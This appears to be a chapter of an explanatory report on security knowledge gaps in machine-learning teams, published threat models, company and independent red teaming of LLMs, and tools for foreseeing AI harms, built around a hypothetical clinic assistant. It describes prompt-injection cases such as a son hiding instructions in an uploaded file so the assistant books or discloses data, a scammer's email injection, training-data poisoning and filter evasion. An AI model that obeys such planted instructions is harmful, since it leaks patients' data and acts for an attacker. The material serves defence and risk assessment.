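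Kakkad and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The test takes the probability of getting exactly the observed table of answers by chance and adds the probability of every other table that is equally or less likely. The sum is the p-value, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Kakkad and colleagues reported only the probability of the observed table, which makes the evidence against chance look much stronger than it is. Some of their arithmetic is also wrong. For privacy education, the printed formula gives about 0.18, but the paper reports 0.001. The last column below shows the results of the complete test, using the counts in the paper's appendix.

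| Background | Figure in the paper | Link reported? | Recalculated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security experience | 0.017 | Yes | 0.80 |
| Security education | 0.035 | Yes | 0.07 |
| Machine-learning experience | 0.101 | No | 1.00 |
| Machine-learning education | 0.056 | No | 0.07 |
| Privacy experience | 0.06 | No | 0.43 |
| Privacy education | 0.001 | Yes | 0.73 |

None of the six p-values is below 0.05, and education in security is no more strongly linked to concern than education in machine learning. "Concern" here means how relevant people thought security was to machine learning. Contrary to what one might expect, only one of the seven people with security education called it extremely relevant, compared with three of the five without. With 12 people, the survey could easily miss a real link, so it can't settle whether background matters.

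The answers about time, money and ethics are also less informative than they look. Most respondents rated ethics as very or extremely important, with convenience next and money lower, but they could rate ethics highly without giving anything up. In interviews by Mink and colleagues, people described actual projects in which deadlines, budgets and accuracy kept security work from being done. The survey can't show whether deadlines matter, because the hypothesis mentions time but the question used to test it listed only ethics, money, performance and convenience. Time appeared elsewhere in the survey only as a possible effect of security on the model.

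When asked about the STRIDE categories, the professionals worried most about information disclosure and tampering, and least about denial of service and elevation of privilege. This ranking may be reasonable for a model that only classifies images, but excessive rights are a central danger for an assistant that can book appointments or send messages.

The students' results are mostly about attitudes. In the easier challenge, they had to type sentences into a model that retrained itself on their input, until it recognised six product categories with at least 80 per cent confidence. Twelve of the 15 solved it. In the harder one, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot to make it misclassify a best-selling cookie, and nobody managed it within 15 minutes. Afterwards, more students than before rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more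 thought capture-the-flag exercises were a good way to learn about machine learning.

This is mildly encouraging, but Kakkad and colleagues advertised for security or CTF enthusiasts, had no comparison group, and asked the students whether they had learned something instead of testing them. The reported link with field of study has the same statistical problem as before (the full test gives a p-value of about 0.07). Only one student had never used a CTF, so the study could hardly have detected an effect of earlier use.

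### Who lacks what

The studies support some parts of a classification of knowledge gaps much better than others:

| Group | What its members often lack | How this could look at the clinic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | How models behave | The engineer assumes that the provider has made the model ignore hidden instructions | Interviews by Siva Kumar and colleagues |
| Machine-learning staff | How attackers work | A data scientist trusts letters from other hospitals because they are in the clinic's own records | Interviews by Mink and colleagues, survey by Boenisch and colleagues |
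| Product owners | Both | The practice manager allows bookings without approval because the demonstration went well | Second-hand remarks only |
| All of them | How users behave | Nobody expects a mother to write about her daughter from her own account | Not measured in these studies |

Many security analysts told Siva Kumar and colleagues that they expected the algorithms in popular machine-learning libraries to be secure against manipulation already. That is an understandable assumption about conventional software from Google or Facebook, which test their code heavily, but a machine-learning library can be free of bugs and still produce a model that an attacker can fool. Analysts also had little information about running machine-learning systems, because these did not produce the kind of logs they knew how to read.

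Machine-learning staff made different mistakes. One person interviewed by Mink and colleagues believed that nobody could use adversarial examples without first breaking into the company's servers, but the company's models were open to outside queries, which an attacker can use to develop such examples. Another trusted the security team to stop an attack before it reached the model, although a dishonest client with ordinary access could have extracted data by asking the model questions. The clinic could make the same mistake about the son who uploads a list of symptoms with hidden instructions. He has a valid account, so a defence against intruders won't stop him.

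Nobody interviewed product owners as a group. The evidence about them comes from practitioners who told Mink and colleagues that clients and managers set the requirements and probably didn't know about these attacks. Their account is plausible, but they were explaining why they had not acted themselves.

The gap about users is an inference, because Siva Kumar and colleagues limited their study to malicious attackers and the other researchers mainly asked about attacks and defences. Some of Mink and colleagues' interviewees did learn about errors from clients or users, but only after a system had gone wrong. A product owner in a small clinic may know the patients well, and so may a security engineer who used to work at reception. The table describes tendencies in jobs, so a team should ask its own members what they know before relying on it.

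### Ways to close the gaps

A shared system diagram can show people which parts of the system they don't understand. Data scientists told Mink and colleagues that they weren't sure how others had gathered or protected the data, and a data engineer knew little about the models that would use it. These gaps matter for an attack such as poisoning, which begins during data collection but shows its effects only after release. At the clinic, a data scientist could draw the arrow from the patient record to the prompt, and a receptionist could add that letters from other hospitals go into the record before anyone reads them. The two facts together show how a stranger's text reaches the model, though neither is alarming alone. The interviews are good evidence that teams lack this overview, but Mink and colleagues did not test whether a diagram provides it.

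Using a named persona, such as OpenSSF's Pang, takes fewer resources. The persona gives an absent colleague a name, a job and a set of worries, so that the people in the room can ask what she would object to. Siva Kumar and colleagues use two unnamed personas, a developer and a security incident responder, to sort the tools that organisations lack. The developer needs advice on secure coding and ways to test a model, while the responder needs instructions for handling an attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues don't report testing the personas with a team. The method is limited because a team can only give a persona knowledge that the team already has. An engineer writing a receptionist persona, for example, would probably not have mentioned that she asks some callers to repeat themselves.

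Placing security staff in machine-learning teams costs more, but it has a well-known precedent in ordinary software. In January 2002, some months after a worm exploited an error in its web-server software, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months and paired security experts with developers to fix known flaws. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, trace the company's Security Development Lifecycle to this close contact. They say that reported vulnerabilities fell by 45 per cent from Windows XP to Windows Vista and 91 per cent from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005.

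These are big reductions, but they can't be credited to pairing alone. The lifecycle included many other practices, the products had changed, and the number of reported flaws depends on how hard people look for them. Mink and colleagues cite a survey of app developers in which involving security experts was a key factor in more frequent security updates, although fewer than a quarter of the developers had access to such experts. That survey, too, was about ordinary software.

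Mink and colleagues recommend having advocates for security within machine-learning teams. One of their interviewees thought proper protection would take three or four specialists and cost millions of dollars a year, which a clinic can't afford. A clinic could still ask its data scientist to spend half a day a month with its security engineer.

Joint training has to involve discussion as well as slides. When Mink and colleagues used examples to explain attacks on machine learning, several interviewees misunderstood what an attacker would need or what would stop one. Only detailed discussion corrected these misunderstandings. Many of the available materials also covered attacks more than defences. A professional surveyed by Kakkad and colleagues suggested purple teaming, in which people who attack a system work with those who defend it. At the clinic, the engineer could hide a harmless instruction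 in a test letter while the data scientist and the practice manager watched what the assistant booked. Each would probably learn something, although the evidence for such exercises is little more than the reactions of the 15 students.

Teams can also restate an attack as its consequence for the business or the patient. A practice manager who would make little of "indirect prompt injection through an uploaded file" can understand "a son can read what his mother told the hospital about him" without training, and can then decide whether the booking note is worth the risk. An engineer interviewed by Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for this sort of information: "If system is spoofed, what is the worst possible outcome?" Knowing the consequence may also affect what a client will pay for. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could bring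 down the whole project.

This is an opinion about customers, and the studies did not compare the two ways of describing an attack. A vivid story about one betrayed mother may also mislead the clinic into spending money on that risk when checking drug combinations would do more good, so the team should state how likely a consequence is as well as describe it.

### Publishing the threat model

All these methods assume that everyone involved works for the same organisation. But the clinic can't invite its model provider's engineers to its meeting. One respondent told Siva Kumar and colleagues that the organisation used machine learning as a service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms, though nothing suggests that the provider had agreed to this.

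*Publish Your Threat Models!* (Kohnfelder and Shostack, 2025) argues that providers should make their threat models public. The paper uses "customer" for anyone who builds a finished product into their own systems or is considering it, like the clinic. Such a customer can learn from a published model which threats the designers foresaw, what they did about each and what they left to others. If the clinic reads in a provider's threat model that the LLM may follow instructions hidden in documents, it knows that it must limit the booking tool on its own side. Kohnfelder and Shostack think that sharing the document only under a confidentiality agreement is less useful, because customers can read a public one before they sign a contract.

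They expect medical devices to be an early case, because manufacturers that sell in the United States already give threat models to regulators. In their example, a hospital is choosing between an infusion pump that sends its logs only to the manufacturer's cloud and one that lets the hospital decide where to store them. The hospital could see the difference at a glance in a published diagram. After the purchase, it could use the same document to check its installation and, years later, to find the patient data it must delete before disposing of the pump.

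The preparation is mostly editing. The provider collects the existing documents, chooses a suitable level of detail, removes trade secrets and internal references, and adds whatever an outsider needs to follow the text. Someone reviews the edited version for security problems before release. Kohnfelder and Shostack advise against deleting threats that the provider has fully dealt with, because customers would wonder whether anyone had considered them. They also want the provider to include its defences, because readers who see only a list of threats have to take the rest on trust.

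Kohnfelder and Shostack disagree with the usual objection that publishing a threat model guides attackers. They say the model describes a design and its protections, and that determined attackers will map the system themselves anyway. If publication would help an attacker, they say, the product probably has a weakness that the provider should fix. They allow exceptions, such as older products that must stay compatible with insecure ones, but think customers should know about those weaknesses too.

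This reply is less convincing for LLM systems, because Shostack himself considers prompt injection currently unsolvable. If the clinic announced that its assistant reads uploaded files and that bookings take effect without approval, it would tell the son where to put his instructions. It could publish the general risk but leave out the attack path, much as Kohnfelder and Shostack allow a provider to withhold the details of a secret defence. Or it could first require approval for such bookings, which would leave it with less to hide. The prospect of publication may be useful mainly because it pushes a team towards adding the approval step.

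Apple and Google have already published the risks and mitigations of their COVID exposure notifications, the Kubernetes and cURL projects have published threat models, and Meta has described one for a private AI processing service. Kohnfelder and Shostack say that publication improved the debate in each case. However, they didn't survey the field systematically, and Shostack helped write one of the examples. They acknowledge that their paper sets out a position and doesn't test its claims. Providers with poor threat models are also the least likely to publish them, so the public examples may be better than what most companies have.

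The law may also encourage publication. From late 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require many manufacturers to include a cybersecurity risk assessment in their technical documentation. Kohnfelder and Shostack consider this tantamount to requiring publication, which seems too strong, since a company can document an assessment without publishing it. The Act also requires products to come with information about foreseeable uses that could create significant security risks, which is closer to what they want.

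Patients would need something different from either document. Kohnfelder and Shostack doubt that more security warnings on a medical device would help the person who uses it, and they expect the term "threat model" to alarm some patients. They also point out that many people need help to use a device, which conflicts with the usual idea that only the owner should have access. The clinic could tell patients in two sentences that anyone who can open their portal account can read what the assistant writes there, and that the assistant may draw on letters from other hospitals. A receptionist could say whether patients would understand this.

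## What companies report about red teaming and what red teamers say

A clinic that cannot see its provider's threat model may still be able to read about how the provider tested the LLM. Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic have described their red teaming, including what kinds of people took part and some of the changes that followed. But some red teamers in China have told researchers anonymously that their managers wanted them to find fewer problems.

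### Microsoft's scheme

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The team describes every problem with the same five elements. The email case below is the paper's hypothetical example, and the other two cases are tests the team ran.

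| Element | Hidden instruction | Person in distress | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that summarises emails | Chatbot | Image generator |
| Actor | Scammer | Distressed user | Average user |
| Technique | Sends an email containing a prompt injection | Talks over several turns about depression or self-harm | Asks for pictures of people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender |
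| Weakness | The model struggles to separate instructions from data | Inadequate safety training | Bias in the model |
| Impact | The user follows a malicious link and loses data or installs malware | The replies harm the user's mental health | The images reinforce stereotypes |

The scheme doesn't assume the actor means harm. The clinic's patient who takes a blood thinner and asks about ibuprofen would fit into it, whereas STRIDE has no category for her. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it than when an attacker extracts it on purpose. They don't explain why, but an attacker knows what to expect, while an ordinary user may believe the answer and act on it.

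The team starts an operation with the possible impact and works back to how someone could cause it. This should make it easier for people without security skills to contribute. For example, a nurse who doesn't know how to attack a chatbot can still say which wrong answers would put a patient in hospital.

In the tests with distressed users, the red teamers played the users. They were working with Microsoft researchers and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on test guidelines that would include examples of acceptable and risky replies. The team also asks subject experts to judge outputs in fields such as medicine. An LLM can grade another model's output for hate speech, but Bullwinkel and colleagues find it less reliable on specialised questions. They don't report that any real users took part.

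The red team only identifies risks, and the product team has to fix them. This gives product owners a clear duty, but the paper doesn't report how many findings led to a fix or who decides when a product team disagrees. The testers sent each prompt to the image generator 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the images by hand, but the paper shows only four pictures and no counts, so readers can't tell how strong the bias was.

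### NVIDIA's team

NVIDIA describes its red team as a mix of data scientists and offensive security professionals who attack systems with the owner's permission. An assessment has four phases: the team gathers information about the system, looks for conventional security flaws, tests the model for weaknesses such as data poisoning, and considers harm and abuse, including bias and models unsuited to the places where people use them.

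NVIDIA says an organisation can give each phase to a different team, with a responsible-AI team handling harm and abuse. It prefers to put all these skills in the same team or in neighbouring ones, and calls the gains in learning and effectiveness "undeniable". It cites security staff who now contribute to academic papers and data scientists who receive credit for discovering software vulnerabilities. That is good evidence that colleagues learn from each other, but it doesn't show that the products became safer.

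NVIDIA's red team looks for three kinds of risk: technical compromise, damage to the company's reputation, and failure to comply with rules. Harm to users therefore counts mainly when it embarrasses the company or breaks a law, much as in Shostack's PHANTOM-B. One of its practice scenarios is a model that performs worse in certain regions. Security staff and data scientists could measure the difference, but they might need someone from the affected region to explain it.

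### Outside experts at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has invited outside red teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the company chooses them. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized natural science, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias. OpenAI staff usually choose the first topics because they have seen the early results, and the outsiders can then add others. For each topic, staff should ideally ask "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

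The version that outsiders test affects what they can find. An early version shows what the model can do without safeguards, but some findings will be out of date by launch. The released product has every safeguard, but the public is already using it. For GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to successive versions for several months before release. Together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, according to the company's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

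Anthropic tests its usage policies with outside experts in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health. According to *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the experts identify areas of concern, and the company then checks how the model responds to difficult prompts in those areas. Anthropic also works with ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, on how the model should respond to people who mention self-harm. As a result, the model need not simply refuse to talk to them.

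The companies report these changes, among others:

| System | Who tested or advised | When | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-processing application (Microsoft) | Microsoft's red team | Not stated | Developers updated a faulty component and isolated it from the network |
| DALL-E (OpenAI) | Outside red teamers | Before release | OpenAI strengthened filters that testers had evaded with words for similar-looking things |
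| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Outside red teamers | Before release | OpenAI added protections after the model unexpectedly imitated a user's voice |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 (OpenAI) | More than 170 clinicians | Update came after the launch | OpenAI retrained the model to respond better to people in distress |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group | During the 2024 US election campaign | Anthropic added a banner directing users to current voting information |
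| Claude's tool for operating a computer (Anthropic) | Anthropic, in its own evaluations | Before release | Anthropic added ways to detect spam and to disable the tool for suspicious accounts |

OpenAI's work with clinicians is the most detailed example. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company says that psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal replies, rated the model's replies and commented on its approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies from the new and older models. They found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic.

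OpenAI's headline figure is higher, a reduction of 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI estimated it from recent use of ChatGPT, applying its own definitions of good behaviour and comparing the results with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. The two comparisons use different older models, so the difference doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated, but only the lower figures reflect the clinicians' opinion.

OpenAI's most recent launch account gives less detail about the people involved. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, mentions outside attempts to break the model's safeguards and red teaming by humans, but it doesn't mention doctors, lawyers or other subject experts. This is weak evidence that none took part, because the overview is a summary and OpenAI refers readers to the system card, its longer technical report on the model.

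### Interviews with red teamers in China

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red team generative AI or work closely with those who do. They used two interviews to refine their questions. Of the other 15 people, six worked in technology companies as red teamers, engineers or managers, including one product manager. Five were university researchers, two worked for outside testing firms and two for government projects. The 15 interviews lasted 46 minutes on average.

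Ren and colleagues count eleven cases in which red teaming began after developers had built the software and four in which it began just before release. These figures add up to fifteen, so they seem to include the five university researchers, and the paper doesn't explain how those researchers counted their own work. Late testing seems to have been common in this group, but eleven out of fifteen may not be a reliable rate for companies.

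Few interviewees used research on users to decide which harms to look for. One company did recruit users, but it chose aggressive ones to act as attackers on its red team. When Ren and colleagues asked whom the testing was meant to protect, the answers included people who believe things easily, teenagers, and "only consumers" of the company's shopping platform.

Late testing helps explain resistance from the organisation, the first of the paper's three findings. Fixing a serious flaw in a finished product can mean redesigning it and missing the release date. One interviewee from an outside firm was testing weather-prediction software. His team got into the system, paused the sensors that supplied the AI, and produced false disaster reports. Managers at first thought the reports might make entertaining publicity. But "they want the blue team to win," he said, meaning the defending side, and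 they angrily told the testers to stop when it became clear that the defenders could not repair the underlying design.

Ren and colleagues also found what they call "mediocracy", in which an organisation does just enough to satisfy regulators. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor online opinion. His job was to write prompts that might make the chatbot repeat one of them. At a social media company, four people divided such a list between them and discussed only the words they had been given. At the invented clinic, this kind of list would not flag the assistant for telling a patient on a blood thinner that ibuprofen was fine, because that answer contains no forbidden word.

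A red teamer at an e-commerce company said her company aimed to be the second least compliant, because regulators were unlikely to single it out when violations were common. She thought being the safest would have made the product worse for customers to use.

The last finding is inertia, in which familiar ways of working limit what testers look for. Testers who know how developers trained a model tend to search for faults in the training and overlook other faults. One manager told testers to avoid any attack already described online, assuming the engineers had fixed it. That assumption may often be wrong, and the testers could easily have checked it.

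Ren and colleagues also count replacing users with experts as inertia. An engineer who tested an AI therapy assistant said that psychologists had advised on its training and that their questionnaires were sound. But users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them the questionnaires, and long assessments made some users anxious. The team shortened the questionnaires, which may have made them easier to finish but could also have made them less accurate. A psychologist would be the right person to check that.

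In the therapy case, the psychologists knew how people react to a therapist but had to guess how the same people would react to software. "Inertia" is an odd name for this, because they weren't repeating an old routine out of habit.

The study has clear limits. The fifteen participants were between 20 and 35, only two were women, and more than half had been red teaming for less than a year. Beginners may not know what managers decided before testing started, and may mistake ordinary delays for hostility. More experienced staff might also have had more success getting flaws fixed. Ren and colleagues recruited participants on social networks and through referrals, so some may have had similar jobs or complaints. The keyword lists also reflect Chinese content rules, and companies elsewhere may face a different legal minimum.

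### Domain experts, timing and independence

The companies and the interviewees agree that testing needs people who know the subject. Bullwinkel and colleagues use experts where neither the red team nor an LLM can judge an answer. A university researcher interviewed by Ren and colleagues wanted experts from many fields to supply the first examples for automated tests. Microsoft's red team relies heavily on its own tool, PyRIT, to create and score attacks. But eleven of the fifteen interviewees had high hopes for such tools and didn't rely on the ones available, which some called inaccurate or unsuited to their needs.

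The accounts conflict on timing, though perhaps less than they seem to. OpenAI's testers had GPT-4o for several months before release, but they needed a model to test, so they too started after much of the work was done. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the clinicians' advice led to an update on 3 October 2025. GPT-5 was already in public use by then. Testers from CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, but OpenAI says they red-teamed the released version.

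The effect of red teaming depends on how much the developers can still change. While a company is training a model, it can add examples of better behaviour. In the last week before release, it can probably only add a filter, remove a feature or postpone the launch. None of these companies describes outside experts helping to decide whether to build a product. A clinic that buys a finished model is similarly limited, but it can still consult people before deciding which records the assistant may read.

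Independence is a harder problem. Ahmad and colleagues say that outside testers reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the conditions for outside assessors. They sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. The company offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and no payment depends on the result. It has approved detailed reports by several organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models.

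These conditions rule out the crudest form of influence, but a tester who hopes for another contract still has a reason not to annoy the client. Ahmad and colleagues mention the related problem that early access can give red teamers an advantage in their own research or business. Readers also can't see any report that OpenAI declined to approve. According to IEEE Spectrum, confidentiality agreements are common in the industry, and companies report results to the public in broad terms.

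The interviewees describe more direct pressure. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers on the blue team. Using outside testers would not necessarily have helped, because the man who tested the weather software worked for an outside firm.

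Company reports and red teamers' accounts also differ on how testers are cared for. Bullwinkel and colleagues want testers to be able to step away from disturbing material, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support and fair pay. Most of the companies in the Chinese study offered no formal psychological support. One of the two women said that managers had gradually shifted the testing of AI-generated pornography to women because men complained or left. This is one person's account of one company, but a company would be unlikely to publish such information about itself.

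Publication incentives can explain part of this clash. Each row in the table of changes describes a problem the company dealt with. A company gains little from describing a warning it ignored, and doing so may harm its reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Even if all the examples are accurate, they may be a poor guide to what usually happens after a finding.

The interviews, unlike the company reports, lean towards criticism. Ren and colleagues asked about challenges and emotional reactions, and people with grievances may have been keener to talk. Anonymity made it safer for interviewees to criticise an employer, but it also prevents anyone from asking the weather company for its account.

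Both accounts may also be right, but about different companies. The red teamer from the e-commerce company thought that Microsoft could take security seriously because it led the market, while companies trying to catch up wanted only to avoid mistakes and keep their users. Confidential interviews at Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic would help show whether the accounts differ because the companies differ or because of who is speaking. Without such interviews, the published accounts are good evidence of what these companies can do but much weaker evidence of what they routinely do.

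*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha et al., 2024) surveys industry cases and research papers. It describes red teaming as potentially valuable, but says that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", a show of safety that gives little protection. That criticism seems fair for the keyword lists, but it would be too harsh on the testers who found that GPT-4o could imitate a user's voice.

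### When an expert can stand in for users

Most of the people who speak for users in these accounts are clinicians, other experts, or testers who imagine themselves in the user's place. Whether these proxies can stand in for users depends on the question being asked.

An expert is a good proxy for users, and often better than a user, when the answer doesn't depend on how users react. For example, a pharmacist knows whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, but the patient asking about it doesn't. Microsoft uses medical experts to judge medical answers for the same reason.

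Proxies also make sense when taking part could hurt the real user. A company should not ask a suicidal person to test whether a chatbot helps, so a trained tester or clinician has to play that role. The therapy company did let users test its assistant, and arranged for a counsellor to speak to anyone who showed signs of distress. The team may have learned through this contact that users disliked the long questionnaires.

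Experts can disagree about whether a reply is good. In OpenAI's study, pairs of clinicians gave the same verdict, desirable or undesirable, 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If two clinicians each approved 80 per cent of the replies at random, they would agree on 68 per cent of them (approving 64 per cent and rejecting 4 per cent). If each approved half at random, they would agree on 50 per cent. OpenAI's post doesn't include the share of replies the clinicians approved, so readers can't work out how far their agreement exceeded chance. A company that hires only one clinician may therefore get judgements that other clinicians wouldn't share.

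Experts are less reliable at predicting what people will do with software. The psychologists could judge whether a questionnaire measured distress, but not whether someone would finish it on a phone when a machine had sent it. A clinician can say that a reply to a frightened person is kind and medically correct, but may not know whether that person will then call the helpline. OpenAI says it also uses data from real conversations and user research to understand such risks. It plans to bring together teenagers, families and clinicians so that its work rests on experience and is "not based on assumptions".

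Experts can also misjudge people who know less than they do. OpenAI asked specialists to try biological tasks with a model trained to answer any request, and to rate how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Using real novices with dangerous material would be hard to justify. But specialists may overrate the help a novice would get, because they may fill gaps in the instructions without noticing or forget which simple steps a beginner finds impossible. Watching novices attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty would be one way to check the specialists' ratings.

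A tester with no regular contact with users is the weakest proxy for them. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that he tried to take the user's perspective, but he was 21 and, as far as the interview shows, had not studied any particular group of users. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that testers ask themselves whether an output makes them uncomfortable. This question is useful for prompting discussion, but a healthy young engineer may be comfortable with a reply that would frighten someone waiting for a cancer diagnosis.

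Research with users can change how serious an error looks. The company that recruited aggressive users had also surveyed some of its users about false weather and disaster alerts. It found that older people who had received one false alert were unlikely to trust the technology again. A tester might have recorded this as a single wrong output. (The interviewee gave no details of the survey, so it shows what such research can add without establishing how older people in general behave.)

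The clinic could test in an afternoon whether a nurse can stand in for patients. Before a few patients try the assistant with invented symptoms, she would write down where she expects them to get stuck and which replies she expects them to misunderstand. If she is mostly right, she can probably speak for patients on similar questions the next time the clinic changes the assistant, but if she is often wrong, the clinic should keep asking patients. Neither Bullwinkel and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues report comparing experts' predictions with users' behaviour, and the therapy assistant is a single case described by an engineer, so it remains unclear how often experts misjudge users.

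## Experiments with tools that help mixed teams foresee harm

Writing down predictions and checking them later, as the clinic's nurse could do, is a fair test of who can speak for users. Researchers have run several experiments on how people predict the harms of AI systems, but they mostly varied the tools people used rather than the kinds of people taking part. A clinic can therefore learn more from these experiments about worksheets and LLM suggestions than about whether its review needs a receptionist.

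### Suggestions for one person at a time

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a plug-in for the web pages where people write and test prompts. The software compares each prompt with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures and displays a warning if many are similar. A sidebar shows the similar reports, along with possible uses and harms generated by an LLM. The user can also open a tree that branches from the prompt's purpose to possible uses, then to the people involved, then to harms. The LLM generates the branches, and the user can edit, delete or add to them.

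The researchers tested the plug-in with 42 Google employees, including 21 software engineers and nine product managers, who each worked alone. Participants first listed possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then considered a program that detects toxic text, using one of three aids: the full plug-in, a version without the tree, or a guide that combined Microsoft's harms modelling with a list of harm types. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally, all participants listed harms of an article summariser, again without help.

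On average, people who had used the full plug-in listed 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first. Those who had used the version without the tree listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer. Some effect of the plug-in therefore lasted, at least for the rest of the session. Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide tired some people out, which could explain part of the difference between the groups.

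In a direct comparison, 28 of the participants listed about four more potential harms per person with either version of the plug-in than with the guide. The count includes harms that the LLM generated and the participant only selected, which makes the difference less impressive.

The plug-in also led more participants to begin with who would use the software, whereas most had previously begun with ways it could fail. One participant reported moving from "protecting the AI company" to thinking about end users. But participants disagreed about harms to people who don't use a system, such as students who feel left behind because they lack a maths app. Some considered such harms essential, while others thought they shouldn't count. A review team with the same disagreement would have to settle it before deciding whether to include affected third parties in its threat model.

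### From a developer's plan to a colleague's objections

In *AI LEGO*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how people in different jobs could examine a design before anyone builds it. They first interviewed four AI developers, two product managers and two designers. Most thought a technical person should write the first plan, and one complained, "My PM often overestimates what the model can achieve." But five described problems when technical staff handed such a plan to others. All eight preferred a plan divided into stages.

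In the resulting web tool, a developer describes the proposed system in linked blocks, one for each stage from formulating the problem to collecting feedback. Colleagues then have two aids for finding harmful choices, one of which is a checklist. A reviewer using it selects a block, sees questions about that stage and attaches objections to the block. For the testing stage, for example, the reviewer considers whether the performance measures are enough to judge success.

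The other aid uses personas. The reviewer describes someone the system might affect, or has GPT-4 generate one, and GPT-4 then writes that person's reaction to the plan. The reviewer decides whether the reaction points to a real problem. GPT-4 can add knowledge from its training data that a persona written by the team would lack. At the clinic, the reaction might mention the danger from a violent former partner, but only if the reviewer or GPT-4 has created a persona of a patient in that position.

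To test both aids, Wu and colleagues recruited 18 practitioners and formed six teams, each with a developer, a product manager and a designer. The developer wrote plans for three systems, spending about 15 minutes on each, and the product manager and designer then reviewed them separately. Teammates were strangers and each met only with a researcher, so no team held a discussion. Everyone used three setups, in an order that varied between teams: Google Docs with Microsoft's harms modelling table, the tool with its checklist, and the tool with both aids.

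The 12 reviewers found an average of 1.9 problems when using Google Docs, 3.7 with the checklist and 5.6 with the checklist and personas. All the differences were statistically significant. The rise from 3.7 to 5.6 is good evidence that the personas helped people write longer lists, because developers wrote the plans with the same tool in both cases. The rise from 1.9 to 3.7 is harder to explain. In the Google Docs condition, the developers also wrote their plans in Google Docs, and five reviewers complained about unclear jargon. Reviewers in that condition may have found fewer problems because they couldn't understand the plan.

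One designer liked the personas but worried that "it's all AI-generated" and that it would take further research to tell which harms were true or urgent. Wu and colleagues accept this and say that generated personas are unlikely to reveal blind spots that come from lived experience. They don't offer the personas as a substitute for talking to the people affected.

### AI in a group discussion

Govers and colleagues studied an AI brainstorming assistant in groups whose members talked to each other. They developed the assistant in five workshops with 28 people, then tested it in ten workshops with 54 others. Six groups considered a companionship chatbot, and four considered a system for monitoring and allocating kidneys for transplant. Half the groups for each system had the assistant.

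The groups also used different brainstorming methods. In a Futures Wheel, people write down the consequences of a change, then the consequences of those consequences. In Empathy Mapping, they choose someone the system affects and work out what that person would see, hear, think and feel. Some of the chatbot groups wrote down ideas without a set structure. The next table shows how many ideas the groups produced in total.

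| Type of idea | Chatbot, without AI | Chatbot, with AI | Kidney system, without AI | Kidney system, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 29 | 68 | 27 | 33 |
| Risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Mitigations | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |
| **Total** | **163** | **242** | **98** | **138** |

The groups with AI produced 48 per cent more ideas about the chatbot and 41 per cent more about the kidney system. (The paper's text gives 22 per cent for the kidney system, but this matches the increase in benefits alone.) The number of risks they identified was only 20 per cent higher for the chatbot and 10 per cent higher for the kidney system. Most of the extra ideas were therefore benefits and remedies, which are useful in an impact assessment but don't help a team much in seeing what could go wrong.

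These totals come from very few groups. There were ten workshops and ten combinations of system, method and AI use, so each combination apparently had only one group. The chatbot result compares three groups with three, and the kidney result compares two with two. One unusually talkative group could change either result considerably.

The study is more informative about when people want help. An early version of the assistant added its own ideas every five to seven minutes, which participants found intrusive and one called "patronising". The final version responded only on request. Groups mostly turned to it when they had run out of ideas or time, and they particularly liked having it sort their notes. Govers and colleagues recommend that an AI assistant give no more than hints while people are first thinking of impacts. It can do more when they group the ideas and decide on remedies.

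Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the AI, so the groups didn't depend on it heavily. But one participant said that people under time pressure became "less critical of what the tool said". The recommendation to use more AI towards the end could add to this problem, because that is when time runs short. A team following it should leave time to check the late suggestions. The study can't show whether months of using AI would make groups worse at the task, because nobody tested them again without it.

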